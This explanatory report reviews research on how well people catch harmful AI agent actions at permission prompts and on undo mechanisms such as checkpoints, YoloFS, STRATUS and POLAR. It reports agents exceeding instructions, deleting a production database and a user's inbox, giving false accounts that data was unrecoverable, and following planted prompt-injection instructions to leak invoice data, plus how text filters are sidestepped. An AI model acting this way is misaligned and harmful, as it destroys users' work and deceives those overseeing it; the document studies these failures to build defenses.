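When an AI agent writes the email with the wrong price, a person is often the last check before it goes out. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in real use and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual actions while the agent works. Across several experiments in 2026, people answering such requests stopped between about 14 and about 76 percent of bad actions. Much of the difference seems to come from how each experiment was set up.

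### What the prompt leaves out

A typical permission prompt shows the tool the agent wants to use, and often the exact command, above buttons to allow or refuse it. Suppose the photographer has told her agent to free some disk space, and it asks to run `rm -r okafor-wedding`. To judge the request, she needs information that isn't on the screen. She has to know that this command deletes a folder and everything in it without using the trash, and she has to remember which Okafor folder holds the originals, whether she has a backup, and whether she meant the agent to touch wedding pictures at all.

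Even someone who understands a command may not know what it will do in a particular project. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a program's leftover build files and rebuild it. The agent proposes `make clean && make` in two different workspaces. `make clean` runs whatever cleaning instructions the project contains, so it may delete temporary files in one project and something valuable in another. Automated approvers that judged only the text blocked both dangerous commands and harmless ones with the same text, and a person who reads only the text can't do any better.

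The problem can also lie in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. An attacker has planted instructions in a supplier's note, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and the user can see the problem only if she knows how the agent made the file.

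### Dangerous commands in a coding task

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment, by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

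The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. An automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, because the testers refused only 6 commands that the reviewer had allowed.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the habituation that laboratory studies found with security warnings. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt would appear. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

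Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results in its announcement that the automated reviewer was becoming the default for many subscribers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that anything in a test environment was safe to approve. Developers have more reason to stop a command that would delete their own work, but they would have to catch dangerous commands at nearly four times the testers' rate to catch even half of them.

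The article also gives no figure for how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in the experiment. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100 percent. The actual reviewer is clearly more selective, since only about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block.

Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions where people approved the actions, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions with the automated reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

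### What a 97 percent approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93 percent Anthropic reported earlier in the year. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

People may well approve an agent's actions without checking them, but the approval rate alone can't show whether they do. The same is true of the rate at which doctors override drug alerts. If 97 of every 100 proposed actions are fine, someone who judges every action correctly will approve 97% of them, the same rate as someone who refuses three in every hundred at random.

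Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to disagree with it. A plan describes the agent's proposed actions in ordinary language, so users can compare them with what they want. However, a rejection may just be a request for changes, and a plan can be unsuitable without being dangerous. Plans probably get more attention than commands, but they also contain more to object to.

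The 97 percent excludes every action that users had allowed in advance with a permission rule. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any instruction, so they allowed nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

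### Rules that mostly say "ask"

People without software backgrounds did much better in an experiment where approving actions was their only task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request.

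One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. A second group of 44 had help from a model, which allowed eight necessary actions itself and referred the other ten to them. This group blocked only 53.9 percent of the overreach actions, even though the model had flagged all seven.

The third group, of 35 people, first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. "Never" rules blocked 31 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

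| Overreach action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved at a prompt by people who had set rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
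| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |

Overall, the people with rules blocked 97 of 245 overreach actions, or 40 percent. After adjustment, that was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that decided every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The "never" rules may partly explain the high approval rate at their prompts, because they had already removed actions that cautious people would have refused. But they can't explain the lower overall rate, which includes those automatic blocks. People may have felt that writing rules had already protected them, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

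Approving overreach isn't always an error. Someone may be glad that the assistant offers to call the airport, even though she didn't ask it to. Approval is more likely to be an error when people had earlier ruled the action out. Before the task, participants had said how they felt about similar actions. In the group with rules, 56 overreach prompts concerned an action that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of them.

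The simulation took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them, but excluding them left only 16 people in that group.

### What "Always Allow" covers

Narrower approval rules may work better. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) explain that "Always Allow" often applies to a whole tool, regardless of what the agent does with it. If a user clicks "Always Allow" when an agent asks to search a sales folder for prices, the agent can later search her entire home folder without asking again.

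Li and colleagues built software that offers rules with limits, such as allowing searches only within the sales folder. In a test, 16 people chose a limited standing rule in 46.3 percent of their decisions, compared with 13.3 percent for "Always Allow" in an ordinary interface. People therefore seem willing to decide in advance when the rule matches what they have in mind, which Yan's four broad categories often didn't. But the sample was small, and the researchers were testing their own software. Before the test, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

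Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions in which agents went beyond the user's earlier permission 291 times. A standing "Always Allow" caught none of these cases, and the new software caught 278. Claude Code's automated reviewer caught only 6, because it looks for dangerous commands and most of these were ordinary actions in the wrong place. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted another project's folder. The researchers defined what counted as going too far, which favored their software. Even so, the reviewer's 89 percent in Anthropic's experiment doesn't extend to overreach in general.

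### Assembling the evidence for the approver

If people approve harmful actions because the prompt leaves out the relevant facts, showing them those facts should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

- An ordinary prompt with a short description of the action.
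- A prompt that also showed the exact details, such as the file and recipient.
- A prompt with those details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order.
- A prompt that contained the same facts as the log but put the relevant ones together in a statement of what the action would do.

In the invoice example, the last interface would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It would also show the user's restriction, but she would have to notice the conflict herself.

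| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Assembled evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Volunteers approved fewer harmful requests with the assembled version than with the plain log, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain (95 percent credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). The assembled version didn't help with requests that were harmful because of a dependency across several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with each interface.

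Assembled evidence helps people catch more harmful requests, but they also refuse more harmless ones and take longer. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, one of them harmful. At the rates in the table, a person who sees the ordinary prompt has a 55 percent chance of approving the harmful request, wrongly refuses about 8 harmless ones and takes 27 minutes. With the assembled evidence, the chance falls to 24 percent, but the person wrongly refuses about 14 and takes 55 minutes. The tradeoff is worthwhile if the harmful request would leak a company's accounts, but not if it would only misplace a file.

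People would probably be less careful over 100 requests. The volunteers made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were harmful, so they had good reason to read each one. The evidence the software assembles also has to be correct. If it misses a step, the user may trust a reassuring statement more than she would have trusted the command alone.

### Habituation or justified trust

People who work with an agent for months may stop checking it because they are used to it, or because it has earned their trust. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in reviews of agent-written code. On GitHub, a programmer or agent proposes code changes in a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for revisions. The researchers studied 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests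 from agents.

The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. Approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, so improvements in the agents over those months don't easily explain it. The size of the pull requests also hardly changed. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

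The case for justified trust is stronger than they acknowledge. A reviewer who works with an agent for months may learn which tasks it does well and how to instruct it. If so, the code she receives will improve with her experience, regardless of the date. The decline in comments doesn't show that reviewers became less careful, since people comment mainly when they want something changed. If the code were better, they would approve more of it and comment less while reviewing just as carefully.

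Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This is the time between the opening of the pull request and the review, so it probably reflects how long requests waited in a queue more than how long anyone spent reading them.

A measure of code quality is missing. Habituation would be the better explanation if reviewers were approving more bugs, and trust would be if they were approving fewer. Both may apply to the same reviewer. She may be right that an agent's code is usually good, and therefore miss a bad pull request.

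### What developers say they do

Developers' accounts suggest that they limit the attention they give to permission prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission prompts, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, 33.6 percent that they skim them, and 20.6 percent that they approve by default. People could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

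Three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but someone who has just asked her agent to free disk space may not find a request to delete the wrong folder unexpected.

Deadlines can also keep people from reading what they approve. One practitioner described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing before shipping it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference. If a rushed developer approves 20 deletions, a system that learns from her clicks may stop asking her to confirm the next one, although she never decided that deletions were safe.

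Developers who review an AI agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful when they approve its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Code review may come too late anyway, because a command can delete a database without leaving a trace in the finished code.

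Knowing about the risks didn't make people more careful either. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. But developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets.

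Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are. Nearly half of practitioners reported reading prompts carefully, but testers caught only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. These findings are hard to reconcile unless people often read a prompt without recognizing the danger.

### Why the catch rates differ

The experiments measured the same broad ability under very different conditions.

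| Experiment | Harmful or unrequested actions | Main task | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers with a coding agent | One in a session that could exceed 50 prompts | Coding | 13.6% |
| Simulated day, every action needing approval | 7 of 18 | Supervising the assistant | 59.6% |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | Judging requests | 45.0% |
| Volunteers with assembled evidence | 6 of 12 | Judging requests | 75.8% |

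The number of prompts explains only a small part of the gap. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, far below any figure from the other two experiments. Their cases were also no harder to judge. The commands they reviewed were clearly dangerous, at least to someone who understood them, whereas many of Hossain's harmful requests looked innocent without the history behind them.

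The share of harmful requests probably matters more, because it changes how likely a suspicious request is to be harmful. Suppose that 80 percent of harmful requests contain something odd, such as an unfamiliar file name, and so do 10 percent of harmless ones. If half of all requests are harmful, an odd one is harmful 89 percent of the time. If only one in a hundred is harmful, an odd one is harmful about 7 percent of the time. A user who has investigated a dozen odd requests and found nothing wrong has some reason to stop investigating, much as Herley argued about certificate warnings.

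Attention to another task probably matters as well. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, and Hossain's volunteers only had to judge requests. Anthropic's testers were trying to code, and each prompt interrupted them. No experiment varied only the main task, so how much of the gap this explains is unknown.

Anthropic's figure is the most relevant to routine prompts, despite its source, because in everyday use harmful actions are presumably rare and the user is busy with something else. The other figures are a better guide to how well a reviewer does with a few important requests and time to examine them. This may be why Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its testers did so badly.

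Under the earlier cost model, a 2-second prompt with a catch rate of 13.6 percent is still worth having because it saves an average of about 3 seconds per action. If the catch rate is 5 percent, as it was for testers after 50 prompts, the prompt takes slightly more time than it saves.

An organization can measure its catch rate by planting bad requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers notice incorrect proposals, with the software blocking each test action before it takes effect. It also suggests recording how quickly people approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. The test needs a fair number of planted requests, since a team that catches 3 out of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 3 to 38 percent. But if many are planted in a short time, reviewers would see more bad requests than usual and probably start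 reading more carefully.

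## Undoing what an AI agent has done

People who approve an agent's actions miss many of the harmful ones, so it matters whether anyone can reverse those actions later. Suppose the photographer asks her agent to shrink a folder of wedding pictures for her website and to book a studio for the couple's portraits. Her software could prepare for an error in four ways:

- It could capture the state before the action, by copying the original pictures to a place the agent can't change.
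- It could run the agent in a copy of the folder and let her merge the changes into the real one later.
- It could save checkpoints of the session, for example before each of her requests.
- It could prepare a compensating action, by finding out how to cancel the studio, and at what cost, before booking it.

Stored copies can bring back her pictures, but for the studio she depends on its cancellation policy.

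### Rewinding the conversation and rewinding the world

An agent chooses each step based on its context, which is the record of instructions, tool results and its own replies. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats this context separately from the outside world. Software can always rewind the context by removing the latest part, but it can undo changes to the world only to the extent that the agent's actions are reversible.

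Restoring only the agent's context or only what it changed can cause problems. If the photographer rewinds the context to before the studio booking, the agent has no record of the booking and may make it again. If she restores the folder but not the context, the agent may keep working from an outdated list of files. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) restore both but keep a separate record of why the abandoned attempt failed. Their method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points in their experiments.

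The context can also be wrong when nobody has rewound anything. In an example from *UndoBench* (2026), a payment service charges a card, but its reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout and may charge the customer twice if it tries again. The benchmark has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios, which test whether an agent that can do a job can also recover from an interruption. Gray's method of numbering actions would prevent the double charge if the payment service supports it.

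Zhai and colleagues also studied users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into those that change nothing, have an exact inverse, can only be compensated for, or are irreversible. When a new request arrives, their software finds the earliest action that conflicts with it and belongs to either of the last two groups. It returns to the point just before that action, reverses or compensates for what followed, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this worked about as well as starting from scratch, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

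Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest point to return to, but their proof considers only strategies that discard everything after a single point. Suppose the agent books a studio and orders flowers, and the photographer then asks for a larger studio. The rule cancels both the booking and the flowers, although only the studio needed to change. The experiment also used simulated tools with reversibility labels, which real tools often lack.

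### What checkpoints in coding tools leave out

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. The software keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session's last snapshot.

The checkpoints cover only the changes an agent makes with its file-editing tools. They omit changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts) and most changes made outside the session. Rewinding also skips files that are links to data stored elsewhere.

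So if the photographer approves `rm -r okafor-wedding`, rewinding won't bring the folder back. If the agent has made no tracked edits since the chosen point, the menu only offers to rewind the conversation. If she does that, the agent will have no record of the deletion, and the pictures will still be missing.

This gap is common. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes it in another coding tool, and so does Anthropic's *file checkpointing* guide for developers who build their own agents. The gap is also serious, because deletions usually go through the shell. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code's built-in file tools, and none of them deletes files.

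Anthropic advises users to keep using version control such as Git. This is good advice for programmers, but it helps photographers less because few of them keep their pictures in Git.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm.

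Of the incidents and attacks, 44 percent involved unwanted writing, 39 percent deletion and 17 percent leaked secrets. Some began with tiny errors. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads "~" as that directory.

Where the reports made it clear, 83 percent of users had noticed the harm immediately, but 40 percent of the losses were unrecoverable and another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair. This suggests that the lack of a usable copy was a bigger obstacle to undo than noticing the harm late. However, people can't report damage they never notice, and they have little reason to report damage they repaired in a minute, so the figures don't measure how often agents damage files.

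Zhong and colleagues traced the causes to the model, the software that runs its commands and the user's review. Many reports had several causes.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The surrounding software's safeguards failed or didn't fit the task | 218 |
| The model chose a wrong action, ignored instructions or obeyed an attacker | 168 |
| The user's review failed | 105 |
| – because the user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
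| – because the prompt was uninformative | 31 |

The software's safeguards often failed because they checked the text of a command rather than its effect. If a filter blocks `rm`, an agent can still delete a file with a line of Python. Confirmation prompts that showed only the command had the same weakness.

Zhong and colleagues think that users turn on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. But prompts might not have prevented those 80 cases. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so many of these users might have approved theirs too.

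Instructions to the agent are also a weak safeguard. In 56 reports, the model didn't follow explicit instructions, sometimes because they had dropped out of its context when the software shortened a long session. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Yan doesn't mention whether she got the messages back. A trash folder might have saved them, but only if the agent had moved them there and hadn't emptied it.

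The agent may also be wrong about what a person can recover. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted the app's production database although he had told it to make no changes without permission. It then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback anyway, and it restored the data.

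Lemkin's case was typical except that it ended well. In the reports that showed how the agent reacted, 68 percent of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11 percent gave a false account. One of these false accounts included invented recovery steps. Users who have just lost data should check the backups themselves before believing an agent that says the backups are gone.

### A filesystem that holds changes back

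To fix these failures, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's ordinary files. It keeps every change the agent makes separate from those files until the user accepts the change. The agent sees its changes as if they had taken effect, so it can keep working.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit them itself.

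YoloFS can undo changes made by shell commands because it records changes to files, whichever program makes them. But restoring a snapshot can't undo an agent reading a password, so YoloFS can ask the user before it lets a command read sensitive files.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a supposed code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight.

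In the remaining three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source code to a new location and deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of deployment. The real files were still safe because YoloFS held the changes for the user to review.

No people took part, so it is unknown whether a user would have rejected those changes. The user's final decision resembles a permission prompt, except that she sees the actual effects and answers once per session instead of once per command. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to spot, but it would be easier to miss in a session that changes 400 files.

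YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it succeeded about equally often (99 and 98 percent).

YoloFS is strong evidence that software can make file changes reversible without interrupting the user more often. It doesn't help with the studio booking, because the booking isn't a file on her computer.

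### Undoing failed repairs in STRATUS

Undo can also help an agent do its job, by letting it try a repair that may fail. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that repair cloud services without human help. Before each repair, the system records the current state and computes a severity score:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L.

Here *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees and *L* the number of unhealthy machines, while the weights *w* set how much each counts. The repair agent can then run up to 20 commands. A separate undo agent reverses the changes if the score has risen afterwards or the system has crashed; otherwise, they stay.

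STRATUS keeps an undo stack that stores the earlier state of whatever each change affected, and its undo agent mechanically restores those states, starting with the most recent. STRATUS refuses commands that can't be undone or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a service starts with a severity of 15. The repair agent shuts it down, installs a faulty version and restarts it, and the severity rises to 24 and then 30. The undo agent brings the severity back to 15. Chen and colleagues call the higher values hidden because the other agents never see them. But the service's customers may well notice, and undo doesn't bring back the sales lost in the meantime.

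On two benchmarks, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as the best earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to undoing and retrying. That is plausible, but the comparison was between whole systems that also differed in other ways.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the severity other agents see never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. They concede that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, particularly for effects outside the system. The score could also miss harm that sets off no alert, such as a repair that corrupts customer records.

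### Looking for a recovery path before acting

An agent that books flights can't rely on stored states to undo a booking, because the airline controls it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a recovery sequence before it allows an action. An expert first lists which tools reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR looks for a matching entry in the list and checks any conditions against the current data.

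It then gives each recovery step a score. An exact inverse scores *w*, the expert's confidence in the entry, which ranges from just above 0 to 1. A compensating action scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss that remains. Irreversible actions and outside side effects score zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

If the expert is fully confident and sets *l* to the share of the price that a customer loses by cancelling, the photographer's $400 flight with a $60 cancellation fee scores 0.85, so POLAR allows the booking. With a $100 fee, it would score 0.75 and POLAR would block it, even if it were the only flight that could get her to the wedding.

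Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The table gives the average reward for completing the task, from 0 to 1, for four of the models.

| Model | Airline, no safeguard | Airline, POLAR | Shop, no safeguard | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
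| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

POLAR improved the result in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, it raised the rewards of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 but made the two strongest models worse. Perhaps weak models propose more wrong bookings, so blocking some of their actions helps, whereas strong models mostly propose what the customer wants. Kang and colleagues mention this kind of explanation but say their data don't establish it.

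The rewards also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. A filter that blocked actions without considering whether they could be undone might also have helped the weak models. POLAR never carries out the recovery sequences it finds, so the experiment doesn't show that they would work. A more useful version might ask the customer about a risky booking instead of refusing it. Kang and colleagues built this option but report comparative results only for the version that refuses.

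### Five classes of reversibility

POLAR needs an expert to describe each new set of tools. Waghmare and Sufi intend their five-level scale to be shared, so that developers can label a tool once for any agent's software to use. They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
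|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery and compensation are impossible | Never act autonomously | 115 |

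Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 (57 percent) are in the irreversible class. Agents use some tools far more than others, so the share of their changes that are irreversible may differ. The classifier can also lower a tool's class for particular inputs. It treats any tool it doesn't recognize as R4 unless a trusted description supports a lower class.

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and gave 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the draft labels. Most of the other 73 ratings were more cautious. His review is not an independent check or a measure of accuracy, because he mainly approved an AI's suggestions in batches.

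The disagreement was worst for the restorable class (R1), which matters most for letting agents change things without asking. The review covered all 31 R1 tools and kept only one in that class. Much depends on whether a reviewer assumes outsiders might see a change before someone reverses it. Until reviewers agree on that, an R1 label isn't enough reason to let an agent act alone.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see when their software would have prompted for approval. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions. Once the agent has read data in a session, the software classifies any action that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

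In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their software would have asked the user to confirm that action in all 29, while a simple rule that asks before any change would have asked in 18. The software would have asked in the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a way to leak data. Users might still have approved the actions.

The reversibility classes didn't reduce the number of prompts. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have shown 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. Saving files before changing them would have removed only one of those 1,904 prompts. Reversibility labels may still make the prompts more informative, but this replay gives no reason to expect fewer of them.

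### Testing whether undo works

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the recovery methods that their labels are based on. In the file tests, an agent edited a document, someone else sometimes edited it afterwards, and the software then tried to remove the agent's edit.

| Later edit by somebody else | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
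| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Merging did best, but it also had to leave overlapping edits for a person to resolve. A tool that restores the saved copy without checking for later edits would destroy a colleague's work and still pass a test that compares the file with its original state.

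The Git tests showed a similar danger. An agent can usually undo its latest commit with a soft reset by one commit, which leaves the files unchanged. But if a colleague has committed since then, the same command removes the colleague's commit from the branch and keeps the agent's. Software that first checked which commit was the latest blocked the undo in this case.

Even with no colleague involved, the soft reset did not fully undo the agent's commit when that commit had completed a merge of two branches. The reset restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. The test showed that the tool's draft label, R1, needs a condition.

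In SQLite, a small database program, an agent could undo creating a table by removing it, but this also deleted any rows somebody had added since. The database's rollback command could not undo an agent's changes to existing data because the tool had already made them final. Software that had saved the old value could restore it, but left the data alone if somebody had since changed the same row.

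Reopening a closed browser tab was less predictable. It recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich text editor, which supports formatting. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't measure how often undo fails in general, but they show that a developer has to test an undo command with other people's later changes in place before letting an agent depend on it.

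## Choosing a safeguard for each kind of agent action

Undo can reverse an agent's file edits but not the emails it has sent, so different actions need different safeguards. A user or developer can choose by asking these questions in order:

1. Can the agent do its job without this power? If so, take the power away.
2. Can the agent act in a sandbox or on a copy? If so, let a person inspect the result before it affects anything real.
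3. Can the software restore the earlier state, and will somebody notice the error while it still can? If so, let the agent act and keep the history.
4. Can the effect wait? If so, hold it for as long as people need to notice an error.
5. If a serious risk remains, who or what should approve the action, and on what evidence?

She can stop once the loss that could still occur is acceptable. The safeguards that depend least on attention come first, as in the workplace hierarchy of controls.

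### Removing powers and fencing off the rest

Many software practitioners already refuse to give agents certain powers. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7 percent said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, 56.1 percent would never allow administrator-level control of the computer, and 23.4 percent would never allow deletion. One interviewee preferred to do any justified deletion by hand.

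Removing permissions can also stop an agent from doing its work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that chose an agent's permissions separately for each task. One model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks, and another did so in 11 percent. Permanently removing a few dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete the production database, is easier than predicting what every task will need.

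Stating a limit in the request takes less work, and it seems to help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave harmless requests to four coding agents and counted how often they did more than the user had asked. On matched scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0 percent of runs when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1 percent when the prompt did not. But agents sometimes ignore instructions or lose them during a long session. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software enforces in every session.

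A sandbox limits what a running command can reach. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands have no network access by default. The agent must name the sites a command needs, and approval opens them for that command only. OpenAI's Codex runs in a container without network access, which Wang and colleagues call safe but obstructive. A sandbox also needs the right boundary. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database to a configuration that let Replit's agent write to production during development work.

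Running a command in a sandbox can also show what it does before it touches the real files. *Shall We Approve?* describes an automated approver that works this way. In one test, a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool, which also replaced a file of source code with a comment. In another, a database update also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both commands because the users had requested exactly those commands. The approver blocked them because it had a report of their effects, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. The sandbox run added about half a second to each command the approver allowed.

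### Applying the questions to five actions

| Action | Limit the power | Sandbox or copy | Restoration | Delay | Approval |
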